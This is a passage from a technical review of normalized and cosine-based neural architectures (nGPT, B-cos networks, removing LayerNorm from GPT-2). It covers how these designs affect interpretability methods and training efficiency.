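Adding a gate like GatedNorm to the copy of the state that each block reads would avoid this drawback. The state would keep its unit length, but the block's dot products with the gated copy would no longer be cosines. Designers would have to choose between flexible rescaling and the simple geometry that makes nGPT attractive for interpretability.

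### Neurons that lower confidence

Some neurons in the last MLP have unusually large output weights but almost no direct effect on which token the model predicts. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues explain how these "entropy neurons" work in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024). GPT-2 Small turns a 768-dimensional final state into 50,257 logits, but about a dozen directions in the state have hardly any effect on the logits. Entropy neurons write almost entirely into those directions. This makes the state longer, so the final LayerNorm divides the whole state by a larger number.

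For example, suppose the part of the state that affects the logits has length 3 and an entropy neuron adds a vector of length 4 at right angles to it. The total length rises from 3 to 5, so after normalization every logit is 60% of what it would have been. If there are only two candidate tokens and the first token's logit was 3 higher, the gap shrinks to 1.8. The first token is still the top prediction, but its probability falls from 95% to 86%.

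To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in loss, once with LayerNorm working normally and once with its divisor frozen. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, freezing the divisor made no significant difference to that change. For six entropy neurons, it removed a substantial part of the change, and in some cases most of it. They found entropy neurons in several model families, including Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. When a text repeats an earlier passage, these neurons lower GPT-2's confidence that the repetition will continue, which limits the loss if the repetition stops.

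This mechanism works by changing the state's length, but the final normalization passes on only its direction. Adding the vector of length 4 also turns the state by 53 degrees toward directions orthogonal to the output embeddings. A unit-length state can be turned the same way, so nGPT could lower its confidence in this way, as the earlier example of such a direction suggested.

nGPT would have less room to do this in its last block. Even if the final MLP returned nothing but an ignored direction, an average α of 0.37 would leave the logits at 86% of their previous size, compared with 60% in the example. A larger cut would need higher eigen learning rates on the relevant coordinates, or several blocks writing in the same direction. The MLP's output also has a fixed length, so a very active confidence neuron would weaken whatever the other neurons in the block write.

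Confidence regulation may therefore be spread over more of the network in nGPT, which would make it harder to trace to individual neurons. A researcher could first check whether the output embeddings of a trained nGPT leave any directions nearly unused, and if so, measure which blocks write to those directions when the model's predictions are uncertain.

### Sequences stored by magnitude

In the examples so far, magnitude rescales other information, but a network can also use it to store information. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks called GRUs to read up to nine random symbols and repeat them. A GRU reads one symbol at a time and has to keep the whole sequence in a single hidden state.

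The smallest networks gave each symbol a direction and each position a scale. In simplified form, the state for the sequence a, b, c is

h = a + 0.1b + 0.01c

The network reads out the largest component, a, then removes it, leaving b as the largest. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network peels off one layer at a time. Since b has the same direction at every position, no single direction indicates the second symbol.

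To show this, they tried to replace chosen symbols in the hidden state and checked whether the network then repeated the altered sequence. They used three methods. In the first, they searched for a separate set of directions for each position, and in the second, for each pair of neighboring symbols. In the third, they added the difference between two symbol vectors, scaled to suit the position. The table gives the success rates.

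| Size of hidden state | Directions for each position | Directions for each pair | Scaled symbol vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The scaled method also works in large networks that have separate directions, so its success alone doesn't prove that a network stores position by magnitude. The case is convincing because the other two methods fail in the smallest networks. Csordás and colleagues suggest that these networks use magnitude because they lack space for separate directions. By their count, giving every combination of symbol and position its own direction would take 300 directions, while the onion needs only 30.

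Putting this state on a sphere would preserve the code, because normalization keeps the proportions of a, b and c. It would also help with peeling, because removing a leaves 0.1b + 0.01c, which normalization turns into roughly b + 0.1c. A lone symbol stored at 0.1 would look the same as one stored at 1, but the model never has to tell them apart in this task because the first position is always filled.

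A normalized transformer could therefore store several items along overlapping directions and distinguish them by relative size, and a linear probe could miss such a code. It is unclear how often transformers would need one. Csordás and colleagues didn't test transformers, which can use attention to retrieve information from earlier tokens instead of packing a whole text into one state.

### Why normalization complicates circuit analysis

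Massive activations, residual sinks and entropy neurons all work because normalization divides the whole state by one number. This division also makes it harder to work out what each part of a model contributes. Suppose an attention head adds (3, 0) to the final state and everything else adds (0, 4), giving (3, 4). The final normalization scales this state to length one, so a token with the output embedding (0, 1) gets a logit of 4/5 = 0.8.

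The head wrote nothing along (0, 1), but it still lowered this token's logit by 0.2, entirely by making the state longer. Without the head, the state would be (0, 4), which has length 4, and the logit would be 4/4 = 1.

Direct logit attribution, a common method, estimates each component's contribution to a token's logit by taking the dot product of the component's output with the token's output embedding. Researchers usually freeze the divisor at its recorded value, here 5, so the method would give the head a contribution of 0. The same problem occurs inside the network, because each component's output changes the divisor for almost every later block. A circuit diagram that included all these effects would connect nearly all the components to each other.

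### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) removed this division from trained GPT-2 models by replacing the varying divisor with a constant, the average standard deviation of the states at that point in the network. The other LayerNorm steps are already linear, so this change makes the whole layer linear.

Replacing every divisor at once ruins the model. Baroni and colleagues therefore replaced them one at a time while fine-tuning the model on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages:

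1. They started with the LayerNorm before the first MLP, fixed its divisor, and trained for some steps so the loss could recover.
2. They repeated this for the MLPs in the other layers.
3. They did the same for the inputs to the queries and keys, and then for the inputs to the values.
4. They removed the last LayerNorm, just before the logits.

A constant divisor works badly if some states are much longer than others, so they also added a loss term that penalizes differences in standard deviation between tokens. An early version without this term worked for GPT-2 Small but not for the larger models.

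The table shows the loss on held-out OpenWebText pages. The control models received the same amount of fine-tuning but kept LayerNorm.

| Model | Original | Control | Without LayerNorm | Increase over control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

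The models without LayerNorm outperform the originals because they had extra training on this kind of text, so the controls are the fairer comparison. The models without LayerNorm perform slightly worse than the controls, and longer fine-tuning did not reduce the gap.

Removing LayerNorm can also make a model fragile. On the Pile, a more varied collection of texts, GPT-2 XL's average loss rose from 2.44 to 130 after removal. The median rose only from 1.01 to 1.09, so a few sequences caused nearly all of the increase. When Baroni and colleagues excluded sequences with tokens that never occur in OpenWebText, the average loss was 2.40 without LayerNorm and 2.37 with it.

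A later version of the paper has a more cautious title, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, and concludes only that LayerNorm is not essential for running these models. The evidence supports this narrower claim, but it comes from models with at most 1.5 billion parameters that used LayerNorm for nearly all of their training.

### Which methods became more exact

Direct logit attribution improved the most. Baroni and colleagues compared its estimates for each attention head in GPT-2 Small with the actual change in the correct token's logit after subtracting the head's output from the final state. The average error was 49% of the average effect in the original model and 58% in the control. It was zero in the model without LayerNorm, because the logits there are a linear function of the final state.

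Removing LayerNorm left attribution patching about as inaccurate as before in a test on 480 prompts. Attribution patching uses gradients to approximate activation patching, a slower method that copies an internal state from one run of the model into another and measures how the output changes. Researchers had suspected that LayerNorm caused many of the approximation's errors, because making a state longer does not change its normalized copy, so the gradient in that direction is zero. Other nonlinear parts of the model, such as the attention softmax and the MLPs, probably cause most of the error. nGPT also has these parts, so fixed lengths are unlikely to make attribution patching much more accurate.

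Removing LayerNorm also kept the first token's state much shorter. In the GPT-2 Medium models, its length grew to about 3,600 with LayerNorm but stayed between about 300 and 500 without it. The share of heads that gave the first token at least 30% of their attention fell only from 55% to 45%. This agrees with Sun and colleagues' finding that attention sinks don't require massive activations.

The entropy neurons stopped working without LayerNorm. Averaging out the three strongest increased the loss of the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect on the version without LayerNorm. This confirms Stolfo and colleagues' explanation, because these neurons cannot scale the logits when the divisor is constant. The model also became overconfident. The average entropy of its predictions, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over tokens, fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the gap between its confidence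 and its accuracy nearly doubled. Baroni and colleagues suspect that the lost neurons explain only part of the overconfidence.

Researchers can use a model without LayerNorm to find which heads promote a token, but not to study how the original model regulates its confidence, because fine-tuning has disabled that mechanism.

### Fewer rescalings or equal lengths

Removing LayerNorm and building an nGPT are nearly opposite ways to make a model easier to analyze. Without LayerNorm, the model never divides by the length of its current state. nGPT does so after every block, which gives all its states the same length.

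In both designs, states still end up at least roughly on a sphere. A constant divisor works only when states have similar lengths, so Baroni and colleagues had to train GPT-2 to make those lengths more uniform. They did this without adding a step that forces states onto the sphere.

The table compares what each design offers for particular tasks. The entries for nGPT and the steering and suppression entries for models without LayerNorm follow from the models' equations.

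| Task | Model without LayerNorm | nGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Attributing a logit to a block | Exact for direct effects | Exact only if the recorded divisors stay fixed |
| Comparing a feature across tokens | Lengths similar but not equal | Cosines directly comparable |
| Choosing a steering strength | Direct effect on logits proportional to strength | Same turn for all states at the same starting angle |
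| Suppressing a feature | Other components keep their size | Rescaling enlarges other components by a known factor |
| Studying how a model regulates confidence | Entropy neurons disabled | Possible, but perhaps spread over several blocks |
| Explaining an existing model | Fine-tuning produces an approximate copy | Requires training a new model |

Removing LayerNorm is better for finding which components directly produced an answer. It also suits suppressing part of the state while leaving the rest unchanged. nGPT is better for comparing features across tokens and layers and for applying the same rotation everywhere, but this advantage is mostly convenience, since correcting for length in an ordinary model achieves much the same.

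Replacing the divisors in a trained nGPT with constants might combine the two designs. Each divisor is the state's length before rescaling, which varies within narrow limits. If every entry of α is 0.25, this length is always between 0.5 and 1, and it is 0.79 when the block's output is at right angles to the state. In GPT-2 Medium, by contrast, the first token's state was nearly ten times as long as the others. Constant divisors should therefore fit nGPT better than GPT-2 before any fine-tuning, although small errors could add up over the 48 updates of a 24-layer model. If fine-tuning could correct those errors, direct logit attribution would become exact, and the states would still have almost the same length.

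## Cosine-weighted layers designed for explanation

B-cos networks extend exact attribution beyond the logits, back through every layer to the input. In *B-cos Networks*, Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022) replaced the usual dot product with an operation that gives the cosine more influence. Unlike the earlier cosine layers, this operation was meant to improve explanations, and several studies have compared explanations from B-cos and ordinary networks.

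### The B-cos transform

A B-cos unit starts from the usual dot product, |w||x| cos θ, but rescales w to length one and raises the cosine to a power B, keeping its sign:

output = |x| · |cos θ|^B · sign(cos θ)

If ŵ is the rescaled weight vector, this is the same as

output = (ŵ·x) · |cos θ|^(B−1)

The second form shows a dot product multiplied by a damping factor between 0 and 1. At B = 1 the factor is always 1, which leaves a plain linear unit. At B = 2 it is the size of the cosine itself, so poor matches lose much more than good ones:

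| Cosine | B = 1, input of length 1 | B = 2, input of length 1 | B = 2, input of length 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 4.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.45 |

The better match is now nine times as strong as the weaker one, up from three times. The last column shows that the input's length still affects the result. Only the weight vectors lie on the unit hypersphere here, whereas nGPT puts the hidden states there too.

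When B is above 1, the transform is nonlinear, so a network can work without ReLU. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a plain B-cos network with nine convolutional layers and B = 2 reached 91.5% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 93.2% when each unit computed two B-cos transforms and output the larger. In that version, accuracy fell slowly as B increased, from 93.8% at B = 1.25 to 92.4% at B = 2.5.

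### Why training aligns weights with inputs

A B-cos unit's output can't exceed the length of its input, and it reaches that limit only if the weight vector points exactly along the input. An ordinary unit can also produce a larger output by lengthening its weights. Böhle and colleagues train with binary cross-entropy, a loss that scores each class separately and keeps falling as the logit for the right class grows. Since longer weights don't increase a B-cos unit's output, training has to turn them toward the patterns that identify the class. A higher B reduces the output of misaligned units further, an effect known as alignment pressure.

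They illustrate this with two clusters of points in a plane. A linear classifier only has to separate the clusters, so its best weight vector for the first cluster changes when the second one moves. With a high B, the best vector points at the first cluster wherever the second one is. The weight vector becomes a kind of prototype that a person can compare with the input.

### One linear map for each input

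For a given input, every damping factor is a fixed number, so each layer multiplies its input by a matrix. The product of these matrices is a matrix W(x), and the network's output is exactly W(x)x.

Suppose B = 2, the input is x = (3, 4), and the first layer has the weight vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0). Their cosines with x are 1 and 0.6. Each output is the dot product times the cosine, so the outputs are 5 · 1 = 5 and 3 · 0.6 = 1.8. For this input, the layer is equivalent to the matrix with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, 0). A second-layer unit with the weight vector (0.8, 0.6) has a cosine of 0.956 with (5, 1.8) and outputs 4.86. Multiplying its scaled weights, 0.956 · (0.8, 0.6), by the first layer's matrix gives (0.803, 0.612). The first input entry contributes 0.803 · 3 = 2.41 and the second 0.612 · 4 = 2.45, which add up to the output.

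For an image, the same calculation gives each pixel's contribution to a class's logit. These contributions add up to the logit only if the network has no bias terms, because a bias adds to the output without coming from any pixel. B-cos networks therefore leave biases out.

Contributions that sum exactly to the output aren't necessarily a good explanation, because many other splits have the same sum. For example, dividing 4.86 in proportion to the squared input entries gives 1.75 and 3.11. The contributions also don't predict what happens when the input changes. Setting the first entry to 0 lowers the output by 3.22, not by that entry's contribution of 2.41, because the damping factors change too. Evidence that these maps are good explanations therefore has to come from experiments.

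### Localization and accuracy in image networks

The main test is the grid pointing game. Researchers join nine images from different classes into one 3 × 3 picture and generate an explanation for each class's logit. The score is the share of positive contributions that falls on the correct image, which would be about 11% by chance. In *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023) ran the test on 500 grids per model, built from images that the models classified correctly and most confidently.

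They compared the built-in maps with methods such as Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. The table gives the localization scores and the accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs. Vision transformers (ViTs) cut an image into patches and treat them as tokens. Their localization scores come from easier 2 × 2 grids, where chance is 25%.

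| Model | B-cos accuracy | Difference from ordinary model, in points | Built-in map | Integrated Gradients, B-cos model | Integrated Gradients, ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9% | −0.2 | 90.2% | 57.5% | 26.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | 73.6% | −0.8 | 92.1% | 50.9% | 23.0% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 77.5% | −5.0 | 69.6% | 31.9% | 23.1% |
| ViT-Tiny | 60.0% | −10.3 | 69.8% | 57.6% | 39.8% |
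| ViT-Base | 74.4% | −0.9 | 74.6% | 55.2% | 42.1% |
| ViT-Base with convolutional first layers | 77.1% | +0.3 | 86.5% | 57.9% | 42.0% |

Integrated Gradients also localizes better in the B-cos models than in the ordinary ones, so the networks themselves have changed, not just the method of explaining them. The loss in accuracy is negligible in ResNet-50 and large in the smallest transformer. In the convolutional networks, much of this loss seems to come from removing biases, because ordinary networks trained without biases were at most 0.6 points more accurate than the B-cos versions and often less accurate. The first B-cos networks also took up to 60% longer to train and run than ordinary ones of the same size.

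The transformers apply the B-cos transform only partly. Böhle and colleagues got the best results when they left the query, key and value computations linear. The map treats the attention weights as fixed, so it shows which patches supplied the evidence but not why the model attended to them.

A map can accurately reflect a network's computation and still be unhelpful. In some of the networks, the edges of the image contributed positively to every class, while the object lowered the logits of the wrong classes. The maps correctly highlighted the edges, which does little to explain why the model recognized a dog. Changing the training targets so that wrong classes no longer needed strongly negative logits solved the problem.

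### Unit length or the exponent?

Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *B-cosification*, converted trained networks into B-cos networks instead of training from scratch. They set the exponent B to 2, removed the biases and fine-tuned the model. They did not normalize the weight vectors, so their experiments help separate the effect of normalization from that of the exponent.

The argument for not scaling the weights to unit length is that later B-cos networks use batch normalization, which divides each unit's outputs by their standard deviation over many examples. Doubling a weight vector doubles both the outputs and their standard deviation, so the result is the same. Scaling the weights to unit length therefore doesn't change the normalized outputs when batch normalization follows.

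The table shows localization on 3 × 3 grids. The converted versions in each row differ only in B.

| Model | Ordinary | B = 1 | B = 1.25 | B = 1.5 | B = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 21.2% | 33.8% | 68.1% | 84.2% | 87.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 24.8% | 45.8% | 86.4% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | 20.2% | 30.4% | 77.0% | 87.0% | 91.2% |

Most of the improvement comes from the exponent, and raising it didn't reduce accuracy, which in ResNet-18 was 70.7% at B = 1 and 71.5% at B = 2. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch with unit-length weights localized about as well as the converted one, at 88.0%. The 2022 networks had unit-length weights at every value of B but localized much better as B increased, so unit length isn't sufficient either.

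These scores come from single runs, and there is no direct test of how unit-length weights affect the explanations. Arya and colleagues tried such weights in six converted vision transformers but reported only accuracy, which rose in five of them. In the largest model, accuracy rose from 76.7% to 78.3%. The constraint may improve accuracy even where it doesn't improve the explanations.

Other details can matter as much as the exponent. ResNet-18 reached only about 47% localization when it kept its biases, but keeping them made no difference in ResNet-50. When ResNet-18's normalization layers also subtracted a stored mean, which acts like a bias, localization dropped from 86.8% to 28.8% while accuracy fell by only half a point.

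Converting an ordinary network into a B-cos model is much faster than training one from scratch. Across 12 architectures, the converted models were on average 2.5 points more accurate than B-cos models trained from scratch, and they matched those models' accuracy 5.2 times faster. Some also beat the ordinary networks they started from, but the converted models had received 90 extra passes through the training data. With the same extra training, the ordinary networks were more accurate in ten of the 12 cases, by 0.2 to 2.8 points.

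The same procedure works on CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. The converted model can show which pixels make a picture match "a photo of a cow". CLIP was converted using ImageNet photographs without their labels. Its accuracy on ImageNet barely changed, falling from 60% to 59%, but it dropped from 54% to 37% on car models and from 35% to 21% on traffic signs. Fine-tuning on a narrower set of images probably made it lose some of its general knowledge.

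### B-cos language models

Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *B-cos LM*, converted BERT and two related language models into text classifiers with B = 1.5. The map now gives each token's contribution to the predicted class. They used three measures of explanation quality:

- Comprehensiveness is the average drop in the predicted class's probability after masking the tokens that the explanation ranks highest. Higher is better.
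- Sufficiency is the average drop when only those tokens remain. Lower is better, and a negative value means that the model became more confident.
- The sequence pointing game joins texts from different classes and measures how much positive contribution falls on the right one. Higher is better.

For ordinary BERT, the table shows the best result from six explanation methods on each measure. The datasets cover news topics, film reviews and hate speech.

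| Dataset | Comprehensiveness, ordinary | Comprehensiveness, B-cos | Sufficiency, ordinary | Sufficiency, B-cos | Pointing game, ordinary | Pointing game, B-cos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 52.2 | 64.2 | 0.1 | −1.3 | 84.5 | 87.9 |
| IMDB | 58.3 | 75.3 | 2.4 | −3.0 | 71.3 | 70.3 |
| HateXplain | 44.9 | 59.7 | 2.4 | −4.9 | 67.2 | 77.6 |

B-cos scores better in every comparison except the pointing game on film reviews. Part of the gap in comprehensiveness comes from the model itself, since a classifier that relies on fewer tokens loses more when those tokens are removed. Comparing methods within B-cos BERT avoids this problem, and the built-in explanation still leads the best alternative by 6 points on AG News, 5 on IMDB and 15 on HateXplain.

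The exponent matters less here than in the image networks, at least for comprehensiveness. On HateXplain, the same kind of map scored 44.9 in ordinary BERT, 57.2 in a B-cos model with B = 1, and 59.7 with B = 1.5. Most of the gain over ordinary BERT must therefore come from the other changes, such as removing biases and using a different loss. In the pointing game, the whole gain came with the higher exponent, as ordinary BERT and B = 1 both scored 70.2 and B = 1.5 scored 77.6.

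Five graduate students rated explanations for 50 texts on which both models agreed. They found the B-cos explanations easier to understand and closer to their own reasoning than those of three other methods. In a test on 100 film reviews, the B-cos explanations took 0.08 seconds and 2.8 GB of memory, compared with 0.76 seconds and 48 GB for the fastest alternative.

Accuracy fell by about one point on two datasets but from 94.1% to 89.9% on film reviews. Twenty rounds of additional pretraining after the conversion raised accuracy on film reviews to 91.8% and also improved the explanations. Wang and colleagues warn against a high B, which makes a model depend on too few words. In the hate speech test set, 49% of the texts containing the word "black" are labeled toxic. Ordinary BERT labeled 53% of them toxic, the model with B = 1.5 labeled 57%, and the one with B = 2.5 labeled 74%. The explanations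 make such a bias easier to notice, but the architecture also made it considerably worse at B = 2.5.

*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, lists these models as the extension of B-cos networks to language. They only classify text, so they don't show how the exponent would affect a model that generates text.

### A test with known answers

In most of these experiments, nobody knows which words or pixels the right explanation should highlight. In *B-cos GNNs*, Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026) built tasks with a known correct explanation for graph networks, which process linked items such as the atoms of a molecule. In one task, the class depends only on eight atoms, the six carbons of a benzene ring and the two halogens attached to it.

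Groß and colleagues took as many of the highest-ranked atoms as the answer contains and divided the number of correct atoms by the number in either set. B-cos scored 0.96 on this task, against 0.83 for the best alternative. On the other two tasks, it scored 0.84 against 0.57 and 0.91 against 0.63. They point out that the score measures agreement with the true answer, not with the model's computation. If a model used the wrong atoms, an accurate explanation of its computation would get a low score.

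These networks predicted as well as or better than ordinary ones on four of six datasets. On the two sets of real molecules, the F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, fell from 0.80 to 0.72 and from 0.79 to 0.73. Alignment may not suit such tasks, or the networks may need more flexibility than B = 2 allows.

### From explaining inputs to finding concepts

All these comparisons concern input attribution, which identifies the parts of an input that produced an output. A pixel map doesn't locate a concept inside the model. The 2022 paper came closest to this by applying the maps to single units inside a network. In layer 87 of a DenseNet-121, Böhle and colleagues found units that responded to wheels, faces and eyes, and confirmed this by inspecting the first 100 images for each. Several other units responded to watermarks. The researchers did not repeat the search in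 an ordinary network, so it is unclear whether the B-cos transform made these concepts easier to find.

At B = 1, a unit with a cosine of 0.5 to its input responds 20 times as strongly as one with a cosine of 0.025, the chance level for 1,024 dimensions. At B = 2, it responds 400 times as strongly. Raising B should therefore reduce interference between overlapping features, though it would also suppress features that are weak but real.

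Removing a feature looks no easier. At B = 2, a unit with a positive cosine returns (ŵ·x)²/|x|. For x = (3, 4) and the weight vector (1, 0), that is 9/5 = 1.8. Setting the second coordinate to zero raises the output to 9/3 = 3, even though that coordinate has zero weight. A linear unit would return 3 in both cases. Removing a feature strengthens the response to the remaining ones by the same factor as rescaling the state does in nGPT, even though a B-cos layer doesn't normalize its input.

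Some newer nGPT designs use squared ReLU in the MLP, so each unit turns a cosine of 0.9 into 0.81 and one of 0.3 into 0.09, up to a learned scale, as a B-cos unit does at B = 2. The pressure for weights to align with their inputs may be weaker in nGPT, because it rescales the whole block's output and a unit only has to be strong relative to the others. To test whether the exponent also increases alignment in a language model, one could train two small nGPTs, one with SiLU and one with squared ReLU, and compare the cosines between their MLP weights and hidden states.

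## Training speed, loss and running cost

B-cos networks and models without LayerNorm usually offered better explanations but were slightly less accurate. Loshchilov and colleagues, by contrast, reported that nGPT learned faster than an ordinary transformer. Whether this result holds up matters because developers are unlikely to adopt an architecture for its interpretability if it makes their models worse or much more expensive.

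### The 2024 speedups

Loshchilov and colleagues trained ordinary and normalized transformers (nGPT) with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on OpenWebText and compared how many tokens each needed to reach the same validation loss. nGPT needed about 4 times fewer tokens when the training texts were 1,000 tokens long, 10 times fewer at 4,000 and 20 times fewer at 8,000. At 4,000 tokens, the 1-billion-parameter nGPT took 20,000 training steps to reach a loss that the ordinary model reached after 200,000 steps, or about 400 billion tokens. Accuracy on downstream tasks improved at a similar pace.

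Each nGPT training step took 80% longer than an ordinary transformer's at a context length of 4,000 tokens and 60% longer at 8,000, which reduces the speedup in total training time to about 5.6 times and 12.5 times, respectively. The steps took longer because nGPT normalizes more often and its normalization code was not yet optimized.

nGPT also handled long texts better. On a test with up to 32,000 tokens, its perplexity stayed stable beyond the length it was trained on, while the ordinary models' perplexity rose sharply.

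The choice of data probably exaggerated the speedups. OpenWebText contains only about 9 billion tokens, and the larger ordinary model needed about 45 passes over it to reach the loss that the larger nGPT reached in four or five. A model learns less from later passes over the same text, so part of the tenfold difference may come from the ordinary model running out of new text. The ordinary model also lacked query-key normalization, which has since become common.

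### Independent replications

Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2025), in *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers*, repeated the comparison using models with 0.5 billion parameters. They trained on 5 to 70 billion tokens from a 627-billion-token dataset, which was large enough to avoid repeating data. The table shows the factor by which nGPT reduced the number of tokens needed in their experiments and in the original ones.

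| Experiment | Text length in tokens | Query-key normalization in the ordinary model | Reduction in tokens | Extra time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2024 | 1,000 | No | 4 times | Not reported |
| Original, 2024 | 4,000 | No | 10 times | 80% |
| Original, 2024 | 8,000 | No | 20 times | 60% |
| Replication, 2025 | 2,000 | No | 1.8 times | Not reported |
| Replication, 2025 | 2,000 | Yes | 1.29 times | 9.6% |

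Against the stronger baseline, nGPT saved about 15% of the training time. Running the finished model took about 3% longer.

Franke and colleagues reproduced the published losses of both models in a short run with the original data and settings, so a faulty implementation of nGPT can't explain the smaller gains. They suggest that the remaining gap comes from differences in data, training length, settings or code. They trained each model only once and didn't test downstream tasks.

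Query-key normalization accounts for much of the difference between the baselines. In a separate test on 10 billion tokens of OpenWebText, adding it to an ordinary transformer improved the result by 2.1%, compared with 3.0% for the full nGPT design. nGPT performs almost as well without query-key normalization, so nGPT and query-key normalization probably solve the same problem.

Hägele, Hernández-Cano and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction of Weight Vectors*, compared a 181-million-parameter nGPT with their own method, which fixes the norm of each weight matrix but not of the hidden states. nGPT reached a lower loss, but much of its advantage seems to come from how quickly its eigen learning rates can change. nGPT stores them as small numbers, so Adam changes them about 23 times faster in relative terms at this model's width.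 When Hägele and colleagues removed this boost, nGPT's loss rose to roughly that of their method.

Putting hidden states on the sphere may therefore add little to training speed once the weights have a fixed norm. However, this is one experiment on a small model, and both methods constrain the weights, so it doesn't rule out an advantage for nGPT over an ordinary transformer.

### nGPT with up to 30 billion parameters

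Loshchilov and Ginsburg published the current results in 2026. They trained hybrid models that replace some attention blocks with Mamba-2 blocks, which process a text in order and summarize it in a fixed-size state. The models also use a mixture of experts, in which a layer has many smaller MLPs instead of one large one. A router sends each token to a few of these MLPs, so only a fraction of the parameters is active for any one token.

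They compared ordinary and normalized versions of the same architecture at six sizes:

| Total parameters | Active per token | Training tokens | Validation loss, ordinary | Validation loss, nGPT | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.21 billion | 88 billion | 1.644 | 1.588 | 3.4% |
| 2 billion | 0.37 billion | 140 billion | 1.523 | 1.483 | 2.6% |
| 4 billion | 0.61 billion | 215 billion | 1.433 | 1.393 | 2.8% |
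| 7 billion | 0.91 billion | 310 billion | 1.368 | 1.331 | 2.7% |
| 14 billion | 1.74 billion | 560 billion | 1.283 | 1.249 | 2.6% |
| 30 billion | 3.23 billion | 1,000 billion | 1.211 | 1.175 | 3.0% |

Small reductions in loss can represent a lot of computation, because loss falls very slowly as models and datasets grow. On the scaling curve that Loshchilov and Ginsburg use for nGPT, lowering the loss by 1% takes about 20% more computation. At 30 billion parameters, nGPT matched the ordinary model's final loss after about half as many tokens. It took about 6% longer per token, so it needed a little over half the training time.

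Repeated data may have helped nGPT here too, but it doesn't seem to explain most of the result. The dataset had only about 500 billion tokens, so the ordinary model spent roughly the second half of its training on text it had already seen. But the saving was also twofold when measured by training loss, which repetition should help to lower.

### Why the optimizer and schedule changed too

The two versions differed in much more than normalization. The ordinary models used AdamW, which is Adam with weight decay, and a learning rate that stayed constant for most of training before falling. The nGPT runs used a modified optimizer without weight decay and a learning rate that fell steeply from early on. They also had a limit on how far a weight vector could turn in one step, separate learning rates for several parameter groups, and a few smaller additions.

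It makes sense to change some of these settings together, because nGPT doesn't need weight decay and its learning rate has a different effect. In an ordinary transformer, weights tend to grow during training, so steps of the same size rotate them less over time, even at a constant learning rate. Weights on a sphere can't grow, so the learning rate schedule has to provide this slowdown instead. Hägele and colleagues found that when they fixed the norms of the weights, the usual schedule, which holds the learning rate constant and then lowers it, worked worse than a steady decline.

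After a warm-up, the nGPT learning rate follows

rate = peak · [1 − log(1 + r/0.05) / log(1 + 1/0.05)]

where r is the fraction of the decay period that has passed. The rate falls to 64% of its peak at r = 0.1 and to 21% at r = 0.5. Giving nGPT the ordinary model's schedule would probably have put it at a disadvantage, but changing the schedule makes it impossible to tell how much of the improvement comes from normalization. Loshchilov and Ginsburg had a limited computing budget and didn't test every component separately.

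They did test their change to Adam. Adam divides each parameter's averaged gradient by the gradient's typical size s plus a small constant ε, which prevents division by zero. The constant also shrinks the update whenever s is not much larger than ε. Their optimizer, GatedAdam, controls this shrinking with a factor

s^a / (s^a + ε^a)

Setting a = 1 gives ordinary Adam, while a = 0.5 gives larger updates to parameters with very small gradients. In the largest model, the median s was about 10⁻⁹ and ε was 10⁻⁸, so the factor was 0.09 in ordinary Adam and 0.24 in GatedAdam.

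Loshchilov and Ginsburg trained nGPT models with 1 to 7 billion parameters using both values of a. They kept the other components the same and tuned the learning rate separately for a = 1. With a = 0.5, nGPT needed about 15% to 20% fewer tokens to reach the same loss than with a = 1. If the largest model gained as much from the gate, it would have needed about 60% of the ordinary model's tokens without the gate, instead of 50% with it, so most of the improvement would come from the rest of the recipe.

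This comparison isolates the effect of the gate within nGPT, but not the effect of the sphere. Both runs used the new schedule and the other training changes. Loshchilov and Ginsburg also didn't train the ordinary model with GatedAdam, which might have improved it too. A fairer baseline would be an ordinary model with the same gate and its own well-tuned schedule.

The new recipe keeps the fast-training eigen learning rates that Hägele and colleagues identified, but sets their speed explicitly, with a peak rate of 0.2 compared with about 0.004 for most weight vectors in the largest model. Hägele and colleagues had warned that such high rates might become unstable in larger models. Loshchilov and Ginsburg used 0.2 at every size up to 30 billion parameters and saw no need to change it.

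### Approximate normalization

Exact normalization requires computing the length of every vector and dividing by it. Franke and colleagues designed a model called anGPT that replaces some of these computations with multiplication by a constant. This works because the lengths of random vectors in many dimensions cluster tightly around their average, so one constant can fit nearly all of them.

Suppose a matrix has r rows of length one and multiplies a random unit vector with d entries. Each squared dot product averages 1/d, so the output has an expected squared length of r/d. With d = 1,024 and r = 4,096, the output's length is about 2, and multiplying by 0.5 brings it back to one. For the update of the hidden state, the expected squared length is

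(1 − α)² + α² = 1 − 2α + 2α²

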